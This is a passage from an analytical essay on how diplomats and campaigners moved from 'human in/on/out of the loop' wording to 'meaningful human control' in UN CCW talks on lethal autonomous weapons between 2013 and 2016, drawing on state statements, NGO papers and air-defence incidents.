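The 2013 memorandum's second example, the sensor-fused munition, poses the opposite problem for the loop terms. This is a shell or bomb that searches a set area for objects matching a programmed pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match it finds. A commander chooses the area shortly before launch but cannot control what the munition hits there afterwards, so by the usual definition she is out of the loop.

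Yet Article 36 did not conclude that she has no control. She knows the area's size and location, and the munition soon detonates or disables itself. If the area is small and the time short, she can be expected to know what else is there and so to judge the risk to civilians. Article 36 did not declare these weapons acceptable either. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, and by May 2014 Article 36 was complaining that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the weapons' target profiles.

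A commander knows far less about what her weapon may find when it searches a large area for hours than when it searches a small one for seconds, even though the human is out of the loop in both cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six civilian vehicles an hour start their engines in each square kilometre of countryside, and that the commander has checked the area just before launch. If a munition searches a square of 200 by 200 metres (0.04 square kilometres) for 20 seconds, an average of 6 × 0.04 × 20/3600 ≈ 0.0013 new warm engines will appear in its area, or one in every 750 launches. If a drone searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, the average is 6 × 100 × 2 = 1,200.

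The law already sets time limits of this kind for some unattended weapons. UNIDIR mentioned the Hague Convention of 1907, which restricts how long unanchored sea mines may stay active, and a CCW protocol that does the same for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. UNIDIR doubted that time limits would be adequate for more autonomous systems, because a user could reactivate the weapon when its time was up, and outsiders could not easily check that a weapon out of radio contact had switched itself off.

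Armed forces may also decide that limits on area and time are not enough. The Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, can search for targets on its own and compare them with a stored signature. Article 36 cited a Norwegian researcher's account of its use in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, and the missile needed extra mechanisms to allow this. The British had moved a human back towards the loop because the surroundings had become more complicated.

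### The proposed elements

By 2016 the three requirements of the original paper had grown into four "key elements". Moyes set them out in his background paper and, with the political scientist Heather Roff, in a briefing for the same CCW meeting. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts with human control over technology in general and then applies it to weapons.

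The first element is that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable machine responds as expected, and a reliable one seldom fails and avoids catastrophe when it does. Transparency means that ordinary users, not only engineers, can understand how the machine works and find out why it acted as it did. The 2013 paper had not listed any of these qualities separately.

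The user also needs accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology and where she will use it. Predictability depends partly on this information, because a machine that always reacts to the same heat pattern can still produce surprises in a street full of traffic. Article 36 accepted that commanders never have complete information, and that a large area of open sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area on land. When surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer time means less control.

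A person must also apply her judgement and activate the weapon while her information is still good, and there should be a potential for timely intervention afterwards. In Moyes's version, the ability to stop the weapon "may be necessary" if it runs for a long time. Roff and Moyes wrote that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process could intervene instead of a human. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, so only a machine could intervene that quickly. The elements therefore do not always require a human on the loop, and having one would not be enough to satisfy them.

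The fourth element is accountability, for the commander and for the wider organisation that produces the weapon and the information. Roff and Moyes argue that this is part of control because people behave differently if they expect to face consequences, although punishing someone after an attack does not steer the weapon during it. They also point out that the law already links accountability to control, because a commander is responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes only if she had effective control over them.

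The elements cover a much longer period than the loop terms usually do. Roff and Moyes arrange them in three layers: design, purchase and training before hostilities; the attack itself; and accountability afterwards. This answers part of Alston's question about programmers and officers, who are far from the weapon when it fires but affect what the operator can do with it. It also makes the standard harder to apply, because each element needs its own threshold for what is sufficient, and Roff and Moyes say that setting these thresholds will be a political choice.

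### Why the attack is the unit

Article 36 wanted control over attacks because IHL regulates attacks. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in its article on precautions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Moyes took this to mean human beings. They must verify the objective, weigh the expected military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and be able to cancel or suspend the attack. He inferred that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, however good its software is. He thought that programming the judgement in beforehand would abandon the case-by-case approach on which the rules rest.

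But the law does not define how large an attack can be. Moyes agreed that one attack can involve several strikes on several objects. If a weapon hits the armoured vehicles in a column one after another, it may be reasonable to call this one attack when they are close together in an area the commander knows. If they are spread over a whole province, she knows much less about what is near each of them. At some point her single decision no longer amounts to a legal judgement about any one target, and neither the law nor Article 36's elements specify where that point is.

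Moyes was more worried that autonomous weapons would themselves stretch the concept of an attack. Armed forces might start to describe a campaign lasting weeks as one attack, approve it once, and claim with some justification that a human had decided. Roff and Moyes therefore put the required control at the tactical level, the lowest of the three levels of military planning, below the operational and the strategic. A general's order to conduct the operation would not count. They presented this partly as a reading of existing law and partly as a way of protecting it. The second claim is easier to accept, because if "attack" already had firm limits, there would be less need for a new rule to maintain them.

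### Control over what?

Others who picked up the phrase often left off "over individual attacks". UNIDIR noticed this in 2014 and printed the phrase with a blank after it, as "Meaningful Human Control over ______?" It suggested filling the blank with weapon systems, the critical functions of autonomous weapons, or individual attacks. "Critical functions" is the ICRC's term for tasks such as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

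Whether a weapon is acceptable can depend on what humans must control. If they must control the system, thorough testing and a trained crew might be enough for the sensor-fused munition. If they must control the critical functions, the munition would probably fail, because a sensor selects the target without human involvement. If they must control the attack, the commander may meet the requirement by choosing a small area that she has just looked at. People can therefore agree that there must be meaningful human control and still disagree about a weapon that armies already have.

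UNIDIR thought each reading could be valid if speakers said which one they meant, but they did not do so consistently. In a statement to the CCW on 14 November 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) asked for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". This is close to the critical functions, although "kill decisions" would leave out an attack on an empty building. On the same day Article 36 (2013), which had coined the phrase, urged delegates to define control over individual attacks, but a few sentences later it spoke more broadly of ensuring control "over the use of weapons".

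The loop terms had a similar weakness, as the X-47B showed, because they did not specify which function the human was in the loop for. UNIDIR nonetheless found Article 36's full version more precise. It considered "loop" ambiguous and "judgment" more passive than "control", and it liked the emphasis on the quality of control and the implied responsibility for each attack. These advantages depended on words that others were dropping. UNIDIR also recognised that people could interpret "control" differently. Some would require an operator to make every critical decision, while others would accept a reliable design with no human in the loop for each attack.

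UNIDIR did not think that the phrase necessarily needed an exact definition. The treaties that forbid "unnecessary suffering", for example, do not define that term exactly. UNIDIR described meaningful human control as an approach to discussing the issue, not a solution to it. Article 36, however, proposed a treaty in its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems* (2014) that would make such control a positive obligation and "by doing so" prohibit weapons that operate without it. Under that treaty, the definition of meaningful human control would determine which weapons were illegal.

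### Heyns takes up the phrase

Heyns, who had spoken only of "meaningful control" in May 2013, returned to the expression at a conference in Florence on 24 and 25 April 2014. Article 36 quoted him in its next memorandum. He wanted states to agree, before anyone deployed such weapons, that every decision to launch a potentially deadly attack must stay under the meaningful control of human beings, "whether in the narrow or wider loop".

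That sentence keeps the loop but uses it differently. In his 2013 report, Heyns had used a person's position in relation to the loop to sort weapons into classes. Now the person may be in either loop, provided that their control is meaningful. He does not define the "narrow" loop in the quoted passage, though it presumably means the decision about a particular target. The "wider loop" is harder to reconcile with meaningful control. In 2013 it consisted of setting a weapon's goals, activating it and perhaps deactivating it. If the weapon launches several attacks after one activation, someone who has done only those things has not controlled each decision to launch. Heyns could have meant that a person in the wider loop must do more than he had described, or that each activation should cover only one attack.

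By June Heyns had dropped the language of the loop. In an interview for the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he said that perhaps the most promising line of thinking was to require states to ensure "meaningful human control" over "every individual attack or use of force". The words "or use of force" are an addition to Article 36's formula, and they cover policing, where officers use force without conducting attacks in the sense of IHL. Heyns said that he and others were trying to work out what the requirement would mean in practice, and that he hoped to set out some of its elements in his next report to the General Assembly.

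Heyns's (2014) report, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, came out on 6 August. Its section on weapons uses neither "meaningful human control" nor any of the loop terms, and the report does not explain the change of plan. Part of the reason may be that the section deals with law enforcement, where Heyns thought remote control was itself a problem. One of his examples was the Skunk, a South African drone for controlling crowds. A person operates such machines, so a human is in the loop, but he doubted that they should be as readily lawful for the police as for an army. Police officers have a stronger duty to consider each person's circumstances and intentions, and an unmanned machine generally cannot arrest anyone. He told the General Assembly's committee on social and humanitarian affairs that such systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", according to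 UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*. Weapons whose computers decide on the use of force would make these problems worse.

Heyns kept the 2013 definition of an autonomous weapon, citing paragraph 38 of his earlier report, but dropped the name "lethal autonomous robotics". He explained in a footnote that "lethal" restricted the discussion too much because it left out the less lethal weapons that police forces might use. The CCW kept "lethal" in the title of its own discussions.

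## What states said at the first CCW meetings, 2013–2016

Less than six months after Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council, the parties to the CCW put autonomous weapons on their agenda. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014), the campaign's record of the first CCW meeting, describes how this happened. In October 2013 sixteen states told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that they wanted the CCW to take up the subject. The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, asked for "an appropriate disarmament forum". That meeting adopted a mandate on 15 November, though any single party could have blocked it.

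The parties asked the chair to convene four days of informal talks in May 2014 on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) gives the full mandate on its page *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The chair was to report afterwards "under his own responsibility", so his report would not commit any government. The mandate did not mention loops, human control or human judgement. Because the parties had agreed only to talk, governments that wanted a ban and those that thought existing law sufficient could both accept it.

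### From the right to life to weapons law

The Human Rights Council had discussed the subject under the right to life, which binds police as well as armies and applies in peacetime. The CCW, according to its full title, deals with weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects", so its delegates had to ask which weapons they were discussing and whether IHL already covered them. In May 2014 they spent much of their time on definitions and on the legal reviews of new weapons that states must carry out under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol, the article from which the campaign group takes its name. Supporters of a ban cited the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent.

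In his annual report of 1 April 2014, Heyns called the CCW's decision "an important and serious step forward" but asked the Human Rights Council to keep the subject on its agenda too (excerpted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2014). Judging from experience with armed drones, he thought states might use autonomous weapons outside established armed conflicts. He also thought a lasting solution was less likely if either the disarmament or the human rights bodies worked alone.

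Some delegations agreed with him. Brazil said on 13 May 2014 that the CCW's work should not stop the Human Rights Council from acting. Mexico said on 15 May that human rights law also mattered because states could use the weapons where there was no armed conflict. But the United States held the same day that IHL was the relevant framework, because it governs the legal reviews. In its statement of 16 April 2015, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the U.S. delegation accepted that human rights law and national law would play "a vital role" for law enforcement and for border or crowd control.

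The right to life stayed in the discussion, and Germany and Croatia both invoked it in May 2014, along with human dignity. But while Heyns had asked whether a machine may decide to kill anyone, CCW delegates who shared his worry had to say which weapons they would rule out.

### Loop wording in May 2014

Representatives of 86 governments came to Geneva on 13 May. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN office there, urged them to keep the final decision to end a life "firmly under human control", as UN Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014) records. Thirty countries made opening statements, and eighteen invited experts spoke over the next three days.

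Most of the statements reported here come from Wareham's summaries, which draw on posted statements and campaigners' notes from the room. She calls them thumbnail descriptions and not a complete record, and at least one of them is misleading. According to her, Norway noted that there were already weapons over which meaningful human control was limited. Norway's own text, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), makes nearly the opposite point, that some highly automatic weapons operate within such tight limits of space and time "that meaningful human control is ensured". The summaries are good evidence of which subjects a delegation raised but weaker evidence of its exact words.

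Seven delegations used or discussed loop terms in those summaries:

- Pakistan used them on 13 May to say what was wrong with the weapons, which were unethical "because there is no longer a human in the loop".
- Germany said the same day that "we cannot take humans out of the loop". It also declared that it did not intend to have weapons that removed life-and-death decisions from human control, so it was stating national policy as well as proposing a rule for everyone.
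- Sweden, also on 13 May, wanted humans "never" to be out of the loop.
- The Holy See agreed with this on 13 May and added that "meaningful human intervention must always be present".
- The Czech Republic used the terms on 14 May to limit a possible ban. It could accept one on "out-of-the loop" weapons that search for targets and destroy them, but not one that covered defence against aircraft.
- Japan offered a reassurance on 15 May. It had no plans to develop weapons with humans out of the loop that would be capable of committing murder.
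- Belarus remarked on 16 May that the phrase "man in-the-loop" was difficult to translate into Russian. It attributed the definition to NGOs, although American officers had used the phrase for years.

Nobody in Wareham's record says "on the loop", although the Pakistani and Swedish wordings differ in how they treat weapons in that category. A Patriot battery that fires by itself while its crew watches has no human in the loop, so on a literal reading Pakistan would object to it. But its crew isn't out of the loop either, so Sweden need not object. Neither country is likely to have chosen its words with the Patriot in mind. Both were rejecting a future weapon that nobody supervised, and either phrase describes such a weapon.

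The terms were also too broad to define the ban the Czechs proposed. An air defence system and a drone that hunts for targets can both operate with the human out of the loop, so to ban one and keep the other, the Czechs had to specify what task the weapon performs. They doubted that any armed force would use a system designed to keep people out of the loop entirely, because trust in any machine is limited.

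Other delegations discussed supervision without mentioning a loop. The Netherlands said on 13 May that the main issue was a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets "without human supervision or intervention". France said that autonomy implied a lack of human supervision. Both descriptions would exclude a Patriot missile system supervised by a human operator.

Governments that wanted to keep existing weapons out of the talks mostly said so directly. France excluded automated or remotely controlled systems, and the United Kingdom understood that the discussions "do not concern existing or remote systems". The United States said that delegates were there to discuss future technology, not drones. Russia also spoke of future weapons. All four made these remarks on 13 May, and they didn't need loop terms because they were mainly distinguishing existing weapons from future ones.

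Two of the invited experts did use the terms. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, asked where the human belonged in the loop. He later said the main reasons for armed forces to take people out of the loop were speed and lost communications. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur opposed the use of armed robots without a human in the loop. Delegates had therefore heard the terms from specialists as well as campaigners, and could have taken them further.

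### Who took up "meaningful human control"

Campaigners had promoted the new phrase before the May 2014 meeting. Wareham writes that, at Article 36's suggestion, the campaign made meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions one of its central messages for the CCW. About fifty NGO representatives planned their strategy in London in February, and in March the campaign sent its members talking points to use with their governments. Forty campaigners attended the May meeting, where Article 36 gave delegates its latest memorandum.

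The phrase appears in Wareham's summaries of eleven delegations. Five of them used it as a standard of their own:

- Norway defined the weapons by it on 13 May, as ones that would search for, identify and attack targets "without any meaningful human control".
- The United Kingdom said on 14 May that it was committed to human oversight and meaningful human control over all weapons.
- Austria concluded on 16 May that weapons without it were contrary to IHL, and called on states to freeze their current programmes.
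- Germany stressed the same day that humans must keep such control over decisions of life and death.
- Argentina, also on 16 May, thought it "of paramount importance" to focus on the concept, because the systems themselves did not yet exist and were hard to define.

Governments used this phrase for several of the purposes for which others had used loop terms. Norway could use it to define the weapon while excluding automatic systems already in service, because it considered their limits of space and time a form of control. The United Kingdom could use it to offer reassurance, and had less to lose than Austria by doing so because it also held that existing law was enough.

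Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland treated the phrase "meaningful human control" as something to investigate. Switzerland asked on 13 May what could constitute such control, and the Netherlands asked the next day how international law could recognise it. Canada was interested in what the phrase meant. Ireland said on 13 May that control had to be effective and not just nominal, and on 16 May it suggested the concept as a topic for future talks. Germany supported the phrase but had also asked what it meant. It said on 14 May that meaningful human control might not be a legal principle but could still guide the discussion.

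The other two delegations that discussed "meaningful human control" objected to it. On 16 May the United States said that the phrase did not capture the full range of human activity in developing and using a weapon. Two days earlier, it had explained that the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive apply from development through to the decision to deploy a weapon in particular circumstances. It also said that machines only match inputs against criteria set by people and do not make decisions.

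While the United States feared that "meaningful human control" left out too much of what people do around a weapon, Pakistan feared that governments would adopt the phrase and never reach a ban. On 16 May Pakistan said that the "vague" notion did not satisfy it if others saw it as an alternative to a prohibition, and that it wanted "clear and common rules". India also complained of a "vague concept" the same day, although according to Wareham's summary it spoke of human control without the word "meaningful". Wareham names only India and the United States as hesitant, which overlooks Pakistan's condition.

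Several governments used their own wording. On 13 May, Brazil wanted "meaningful supervision" before anyone took a life. On 15 May, France spoke of "permanent human control" and wanted humans to remain the sole point of decision, and Mexico asked for "a significant level of human control". Croatia called human control "vital" on 16 May, and New Zealand expected it to be a key area of future work.

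On 15 May Israel proposed that states assess each system case by case, without taking up any of these formulas. It suggested that a human could simplify a weapon's surroundings by limiting the territory, targets and tasks, and could program the weapon to wait for human input when a situation was unclear. Most of this resembles the limits of area and time that Article 36 had written about. Israel offered them as reasons why such weapons might comply with IHL, whereas Article 36 argued that a weapon without them should be illegal.

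### The chair's report and the campaigners' accounts

Simon-Michel circulated a draft of his report on the last afternoon and made only small corrections. Delegates did not debate the text, since it was the chair's own. He wrote that "many interventions stressed that the notion of meaningful human control could be useful" for addressing the question of autonomy, and that others thought the concept needed further study. He listed the ability to select and engage a target without human intervention as a feature of autonomy. Wareham's summary of his report contains no loop terms.

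Campaigners described the outcome more boldly. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace league, wrote in *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* that the need to maintain meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions had emerged as "the primary point of common ground", and that the chair's report reflected this "emerging consensus". Wareham uses the same two expressions. She names ten states among those that had highlighted the importance of such control: Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

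Her own summaries support the claim for four of the ten states. Austria, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom endorsed the standard in those words. Croatia, France and Mexico used other words, and Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland wanted to explore the concept. The chair had claimed less. He counted interventions rather than governments, and one government can intervene many times. A government can also call a notion useful for a discussion without accepting it as a rule.

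States agreed on something broader and vaguer than the campaigners' phrase. Summing up the technical sessions on 16 May, the German ambassador, Michael Biontino, said he had found "a widespread understanding that some sort of human control should always be maintained", but no clear definition of that control. Switzerland noted a broad consensus against weapons without "any genuine form of human control". A government that thought testing and a careful decision to deploy were enough control could have accepted either statement.

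*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN research institute UNIDIR, was closer to the chair's account. It reported that many states had welcomed the concept as a useful basis for discussion and that others wanted more work on it. Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) also quoted the chair's sentence correctly, although the group had more reason than anyone to exaggerate. The remarks noted that states were speaking of "meaningful", "adequate" or "sufficient" human control, or of human judgement, and asked them to explain what they meant.

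### From November 2014 to April 2015

On 13 November 2014, the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) supported more talks on what it called "lethal fully autonomous weapons systems". The parties agreed to a second informal meeting, with almost the same mandate. Chile told them that significant human control over weapons was an "ethical imperative", whatever the technology. Israel preferred "appropriate human judgment" and argued that states already built it into the design, testing and deployment of their weapons. A separate requirement of meaningful human control was therefore unnecessary in its view. Both spoke at the annual meeting of 13 and 14 November, and the quotations come from Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for CCW delegates. (IHRC is the Harvard clinic that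 had co-written *Losing Humanity*.)

Biontino chaired the second meeting, from 13 to 17 April 2015. More governments spoke about human control than in 2014, and some that had only asked questions or used other wording that year were more definite. Croatia, which had spoken simply of human control in 2014, said on 13 April that a ban on weapons without meaningful human control "should not be something unthinkable". Denmark said that "[a]ll use of force must remain under meaningful human control". The Netherlands called the notion important for the discussion. Colombia said on 17 April that ensuring human control required multilateral regulation.

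In 2014 the Czech Republic had used the loop to define the ban it could accept. In April 2015 it said that "the decision to end somebody's life must remain under meaningful human control", and conceded that the challenging part was to establish what that would entail. Japan, which had used loop wording to describe its own plans, called on 13 April for "in-depth discussions" of meaningful human control and warned that consensus would not be easy. Germany, Sweden and the Holy See also spoke about human control in 2015, so five of the seven delegations that had mentioned the loop in 2014 now spoke of control. They had not necessarily abandoned the loop wording, since Germany, Japan and the Holy See had used both in 2014.

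Some governments also gave reasons in 2015 for keeping humans in control that had little to do with the choice of phrase. South Korea said on 13 April that weapons without meaningful human control risked malfunctions, a gap in accountability and ethical problems. Poland thought that "human or institutional oversight" upheld accountability, a wording that allows an organisation to do the overseeing. The Holy See went furthest. In a paper of 16 April, it said that using a weapon whose behaviour "we cannot completely control" was "fundamentally immoral", a standard that few weapons would meet if it were applied literally.

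The United States kept to its own standard, and on 13 April it again asked states to "ensure appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch and IHRC thought this seemed to aim at the same idea as meaningful human control, though the connotations might differ. They found that by March 2016, states that had addressed the issue had used "control" more often than "judgment".

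In its official press account of the meeting, UN Geneva said that people generally understood fully autonomous weapons to be ones that could identify and attack a target "without human supervision". Like the Dutch and French descriptions of 2014, this left out supervised weapons, the middle of the three loop categories.

### Counting the mentions

Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted the states that mentioned human control, in any form, in statements on the CCW's web page. They found at least nine for May 2014 and at least 27 for 2015. The first three rows below are tallies from Wareham's summaries of the May 2014 meeting, and the last two are the memorandum's figures. Each delegation counts once, however often it spoke.

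| Delegations that | May 2014 | 2015 | April 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used or discussed loop wording (Wareham) | 7 | not counted | not counted |
| used or discussed the phrase "meaningful human control" (Wareham) | 11 | not counted | not counted |
| mentioned human control in any form (Wareham) | 18 | not counted | not counted |
| mentioned human control in a posted statement (Human Rights Watch and IHRC) | at least 9 | at least 27 | not counted |
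| said in a posted statement that human control was necessary (Human Rights Watch and IHRC) | at least 3 | at least 12 | not counted |

The third and fourth rows show that the rise from nine to 27 is partly an effect of the method. Wareham's summaries list eighteen delegations that talked about human control in May 2014, while the posted statements give only nine. The eighteen include Britain, France and the United States, none of which are among the nine. If eighteen is the right figure to compare with 27, the number rose by half instead of tripling. Even that comparison is rough, because the 2015 figure leaves out anything delegates said in the room that nobody posted. It may also cover more than one meeting, since Iraq is among the 27 and the Iraqi statement cited in the memorandum dates from the annual meeting in November 2015.

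The count is also a poor measure of support for the campaigners' phrase. The 27 include Israel, which thought the requirement superfluous, and India, which had found the concept vague. According to the memorandum's text, at least 18 states had asked for further discussion of human control, but its footnote lists only 16. One of the 16 was the Czech Republic, which had accepted the standard but didn't know what it required.

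The table gives a figure for loop wording only for 2014, so it cannot show whether delegates used such wording less over time. "Meaningful human control" was already more common at that first meeting, where eleven delegations mentioned it and seven used loop wording. The margin is small, and some of the eleven mentioned the phrase only to question it.

### April 2016 and the decision to set up an expert group

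In November 2015 the parties agreed to a third meeting, again chaired by Biontino, as Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) reported. He would still write a report in his personal capacity, but this time the mandate, which UNODA reproduces, also allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus.

By then human rights bodies had gone further than the CCW. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, interpreting the right to life in its regional charter, wrote that police officers who use advanced technology must remain personally in control of any release of force. It added that in armed conflict, any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". In February 2016 two UN special rapporteurs, including the one on executions, recommended in a report on the policing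 of assemblies that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Both texts covered policing, which the CCW's discussions barely touched, and could be published without the agreement of every military power, though neither binds governments as a treaty would.

The third CCW meeting ran from 11 to 15 April 2016. Thirty-five delegations spoke in the general debate on the first day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* (2016). In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016), speaking for the United States, hoped the week would help identify recommendations for future work. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016) asked states to build on the need for human control, "whether 'meaningful', 'appropriate' or 'effective'", and treated the choice of adjective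 as secondary. In Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), two participants wrote that an observer's list of the main issues from 2014, which included definitions, human control and accountability, still summed up the debate two years later.

The loop terms were also still in use. In its press release before the meeting, Human Rights Watch used them to describe how weapons were changing, warning of a rapid movement from human "in-the-loop" weapons towards "out-of-the-loop" ones. For the legal requirement it wanted, the same release used the term "meaningful human control".

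Governments still disagreed widely about whether they needed new law. By November 2015 nine had called for a ban, up from five in May 2014. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued that calling for a ban amounted to requiring meaningful human control. Pakistan, one of the nine, had treated a ban and such a requirement as different in 2014. Article 36 wrote in April 2016 that the United Kingdom appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law on the subject.

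Biontino presented his report to a preparatory committee on 1 September 2016. Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* described widespread support there for a recommendation to create a Group of Governmental Experts. In December, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the group and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, on terms quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). The group's subject was still "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", the description the parties had agreed in November 2013.

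## Why delegates preferred control to loop position

In Wareham's summaries of the first CCW meeting, no delegate rejected the loop terms because they described weapons badly. Belarus came closest, but it complained about translation. Delegates said what they wanted from human control, but most of the criticism of the loop terms came from commentators, some of it years later. Lobbying may explain part of the change, since campaigners had spent months presenting the phrase "meaningful human control" to governments before the meeting.

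Four other explanations are worth testing. First, the loop terms describe a person's position but not whether she can exercise judgment. Second, the loop has no fixed boundary. Third, the terms classify weapons, while IHL mostly regulates attacks. Fourth, governments could agree to demand control without first defining the weapon or condemning systems they already owned.

### Supervisors who cannot judge

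Some delegates worried about control that existed in name only, as Ireland did in May 2014. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the CCW's expert group that some states added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to "human control" to emphasise that it should not be illusory. This is a campaigning organisation's account of what governments meant, but it agrees with Ireland's own statement. Neither Ireland nor Human Rights Watch compared control with loop position in these statements.

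The worry still applies to the loop, because a supervisor counts as "on the loop" if the weapon's design gives her a veto. Early in the Iraq War of 2003, American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Schmitt and Thurnher classify the Patriot as "on the loop", and therefore as a supervised weapon. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) cites the shootdowns as a real case of the "accountability gap", in which a weapon hits the wrong target and possibly no human is responsible, because no human chose that target.

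The American government drew a different lesson. Its working paper for the expert group, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), cited studies of the Patriot accidents as evidence that operator error often causes such failures. It said that better training and closer adherence to established procedures could prevent them. On this view, the supervisor's position was sound, but the army had to prepare people better for it.

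Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, think the problem lies in the operator's job itself. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world, then examined four cases of such systems shooting down aircraft: Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020, and the Patriot shootdowns. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The systems were too fast and complex for a person to deliberate about a particular target.

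Bode and Watts list three requirements for an operator's control to be meaningful. She must understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, and she must understand the situation around the target. She must also be able to scrutinise the machine's choice rather than trust it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but "not a panacea", and on this point they disagree with the American government.

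They chose cases that had gone wrong, so their evidence does not show how often supervision fails, and a list of a weapon's features does not show what its crew understands. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems and noted that armed forces had used them for decades with little dispute about their legality.

But a good record is weak evidence that the supervisors are doing anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery tracks 2,000 objects and its computer mislabels two of them, both friendly aircraft, as missiles. A crew that never overrides the computer is right about 1,998 objects. A crew that checks every track and catches one of the two mistakes is right about 1,999. Their results are almost the same, even though only the second crew is supervising.

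A defender of the loop terms could answer that they need only a qualifier. Heyns had already called an ineffective supervisor "de facto out of the loop". That works, but applying it means asking how much the supervisor knows and how much time she has, the same questions Article 36 wanted to ask about control. "Control" also needs a qualifier, as Lord Astor's promise showed, and diplomats could have demanded a human "meaningfully in the loop" instead. The evidence on supervision therefore explains why governments wanted a standard of quality, but it doesn't explain very well why they attached that standard to "control".

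### Where the loop begins and ends

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, first objects that the loop's boundary is uncertain. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The same driver in the same car is in the loop if the loop includes switching the system on and steering, but on the loop if it includes only the management of speed and distance, because she is merely watching that.

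DiNapoli finds the same difficulty in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, compared the pilot of the crewed aircraft to somebody "calling plays" in American football. DiNapoli thinks it is tempting to describe such a pilot as on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considered a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. DiNapoli also cites Joseph Chapa, who imagined a swarm of autonomous drones and argued that one could describe the humans as in, on or out of the loop.

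These are a commentator's reasons, published in 2026. None of the seven delegations that used or discussed loop wording in May 2014 complained about the loop's boundary, at least in Wareham's summaries. Leaving it undefined may even have suited some governments, because a loop drawn widely enough includes a human whatever the weapon does.

The phrase "meaningful human control" did not settle the loop's boundary either, since a government could adopt it and still draw the loop where it liked. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) describes the Dutch view that commanders could exercise such control when they planned an attack. The paper calls this the "wider loop" approach, after the kind of human role that Heyns had described in 2013.

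Horowitz and Scharre saw this problem in 2015, when they asked whether meaningful control belongs to the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or the engineers who design the weapon. UNIDIR had already noted that "control" in military language includes collecting intelligence, identifying the target, weighing proportionality and deciding to attack, and had asked whether a person must exercise meaningful control at every stage. Article 36's full phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", has a clearer boundary than the loop, but few people used it in full.

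### A munition that hunts radars

The radar-hunting Harpy shows how much depends on the boundary. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that stays in the air over an area while searching for targets that match preset criteria. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019) says that it can search for up to two and a half hours, a figure he takes from Scharre, and that no operator controls it during that time.

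On a narrow reading, the Harpy's loop starts when the munition detects a radar and ends when it hits the radar. Nobody approves the choice of target or can stop the dive, so the human is out of the loop. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, classifies the Harpy this way. On a wide reading, the loop also includes deciding that there are enemy radars worth attacking, choosing where to search, and launching the weapon. The Harpy cannot attack anything until a person has done all this, so the human is in the loop. Alston classified it as in the loop in 2010, though he didn't say how he defined the loop. The two classifications can therefore differ without either writer having misunderstood the weapon.

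Meaningful human control raises questions about how the weapon is used. The table applies these questions to two imaginary missions with the same munition. All the details are invented except the longer search time, which comes from Cook.

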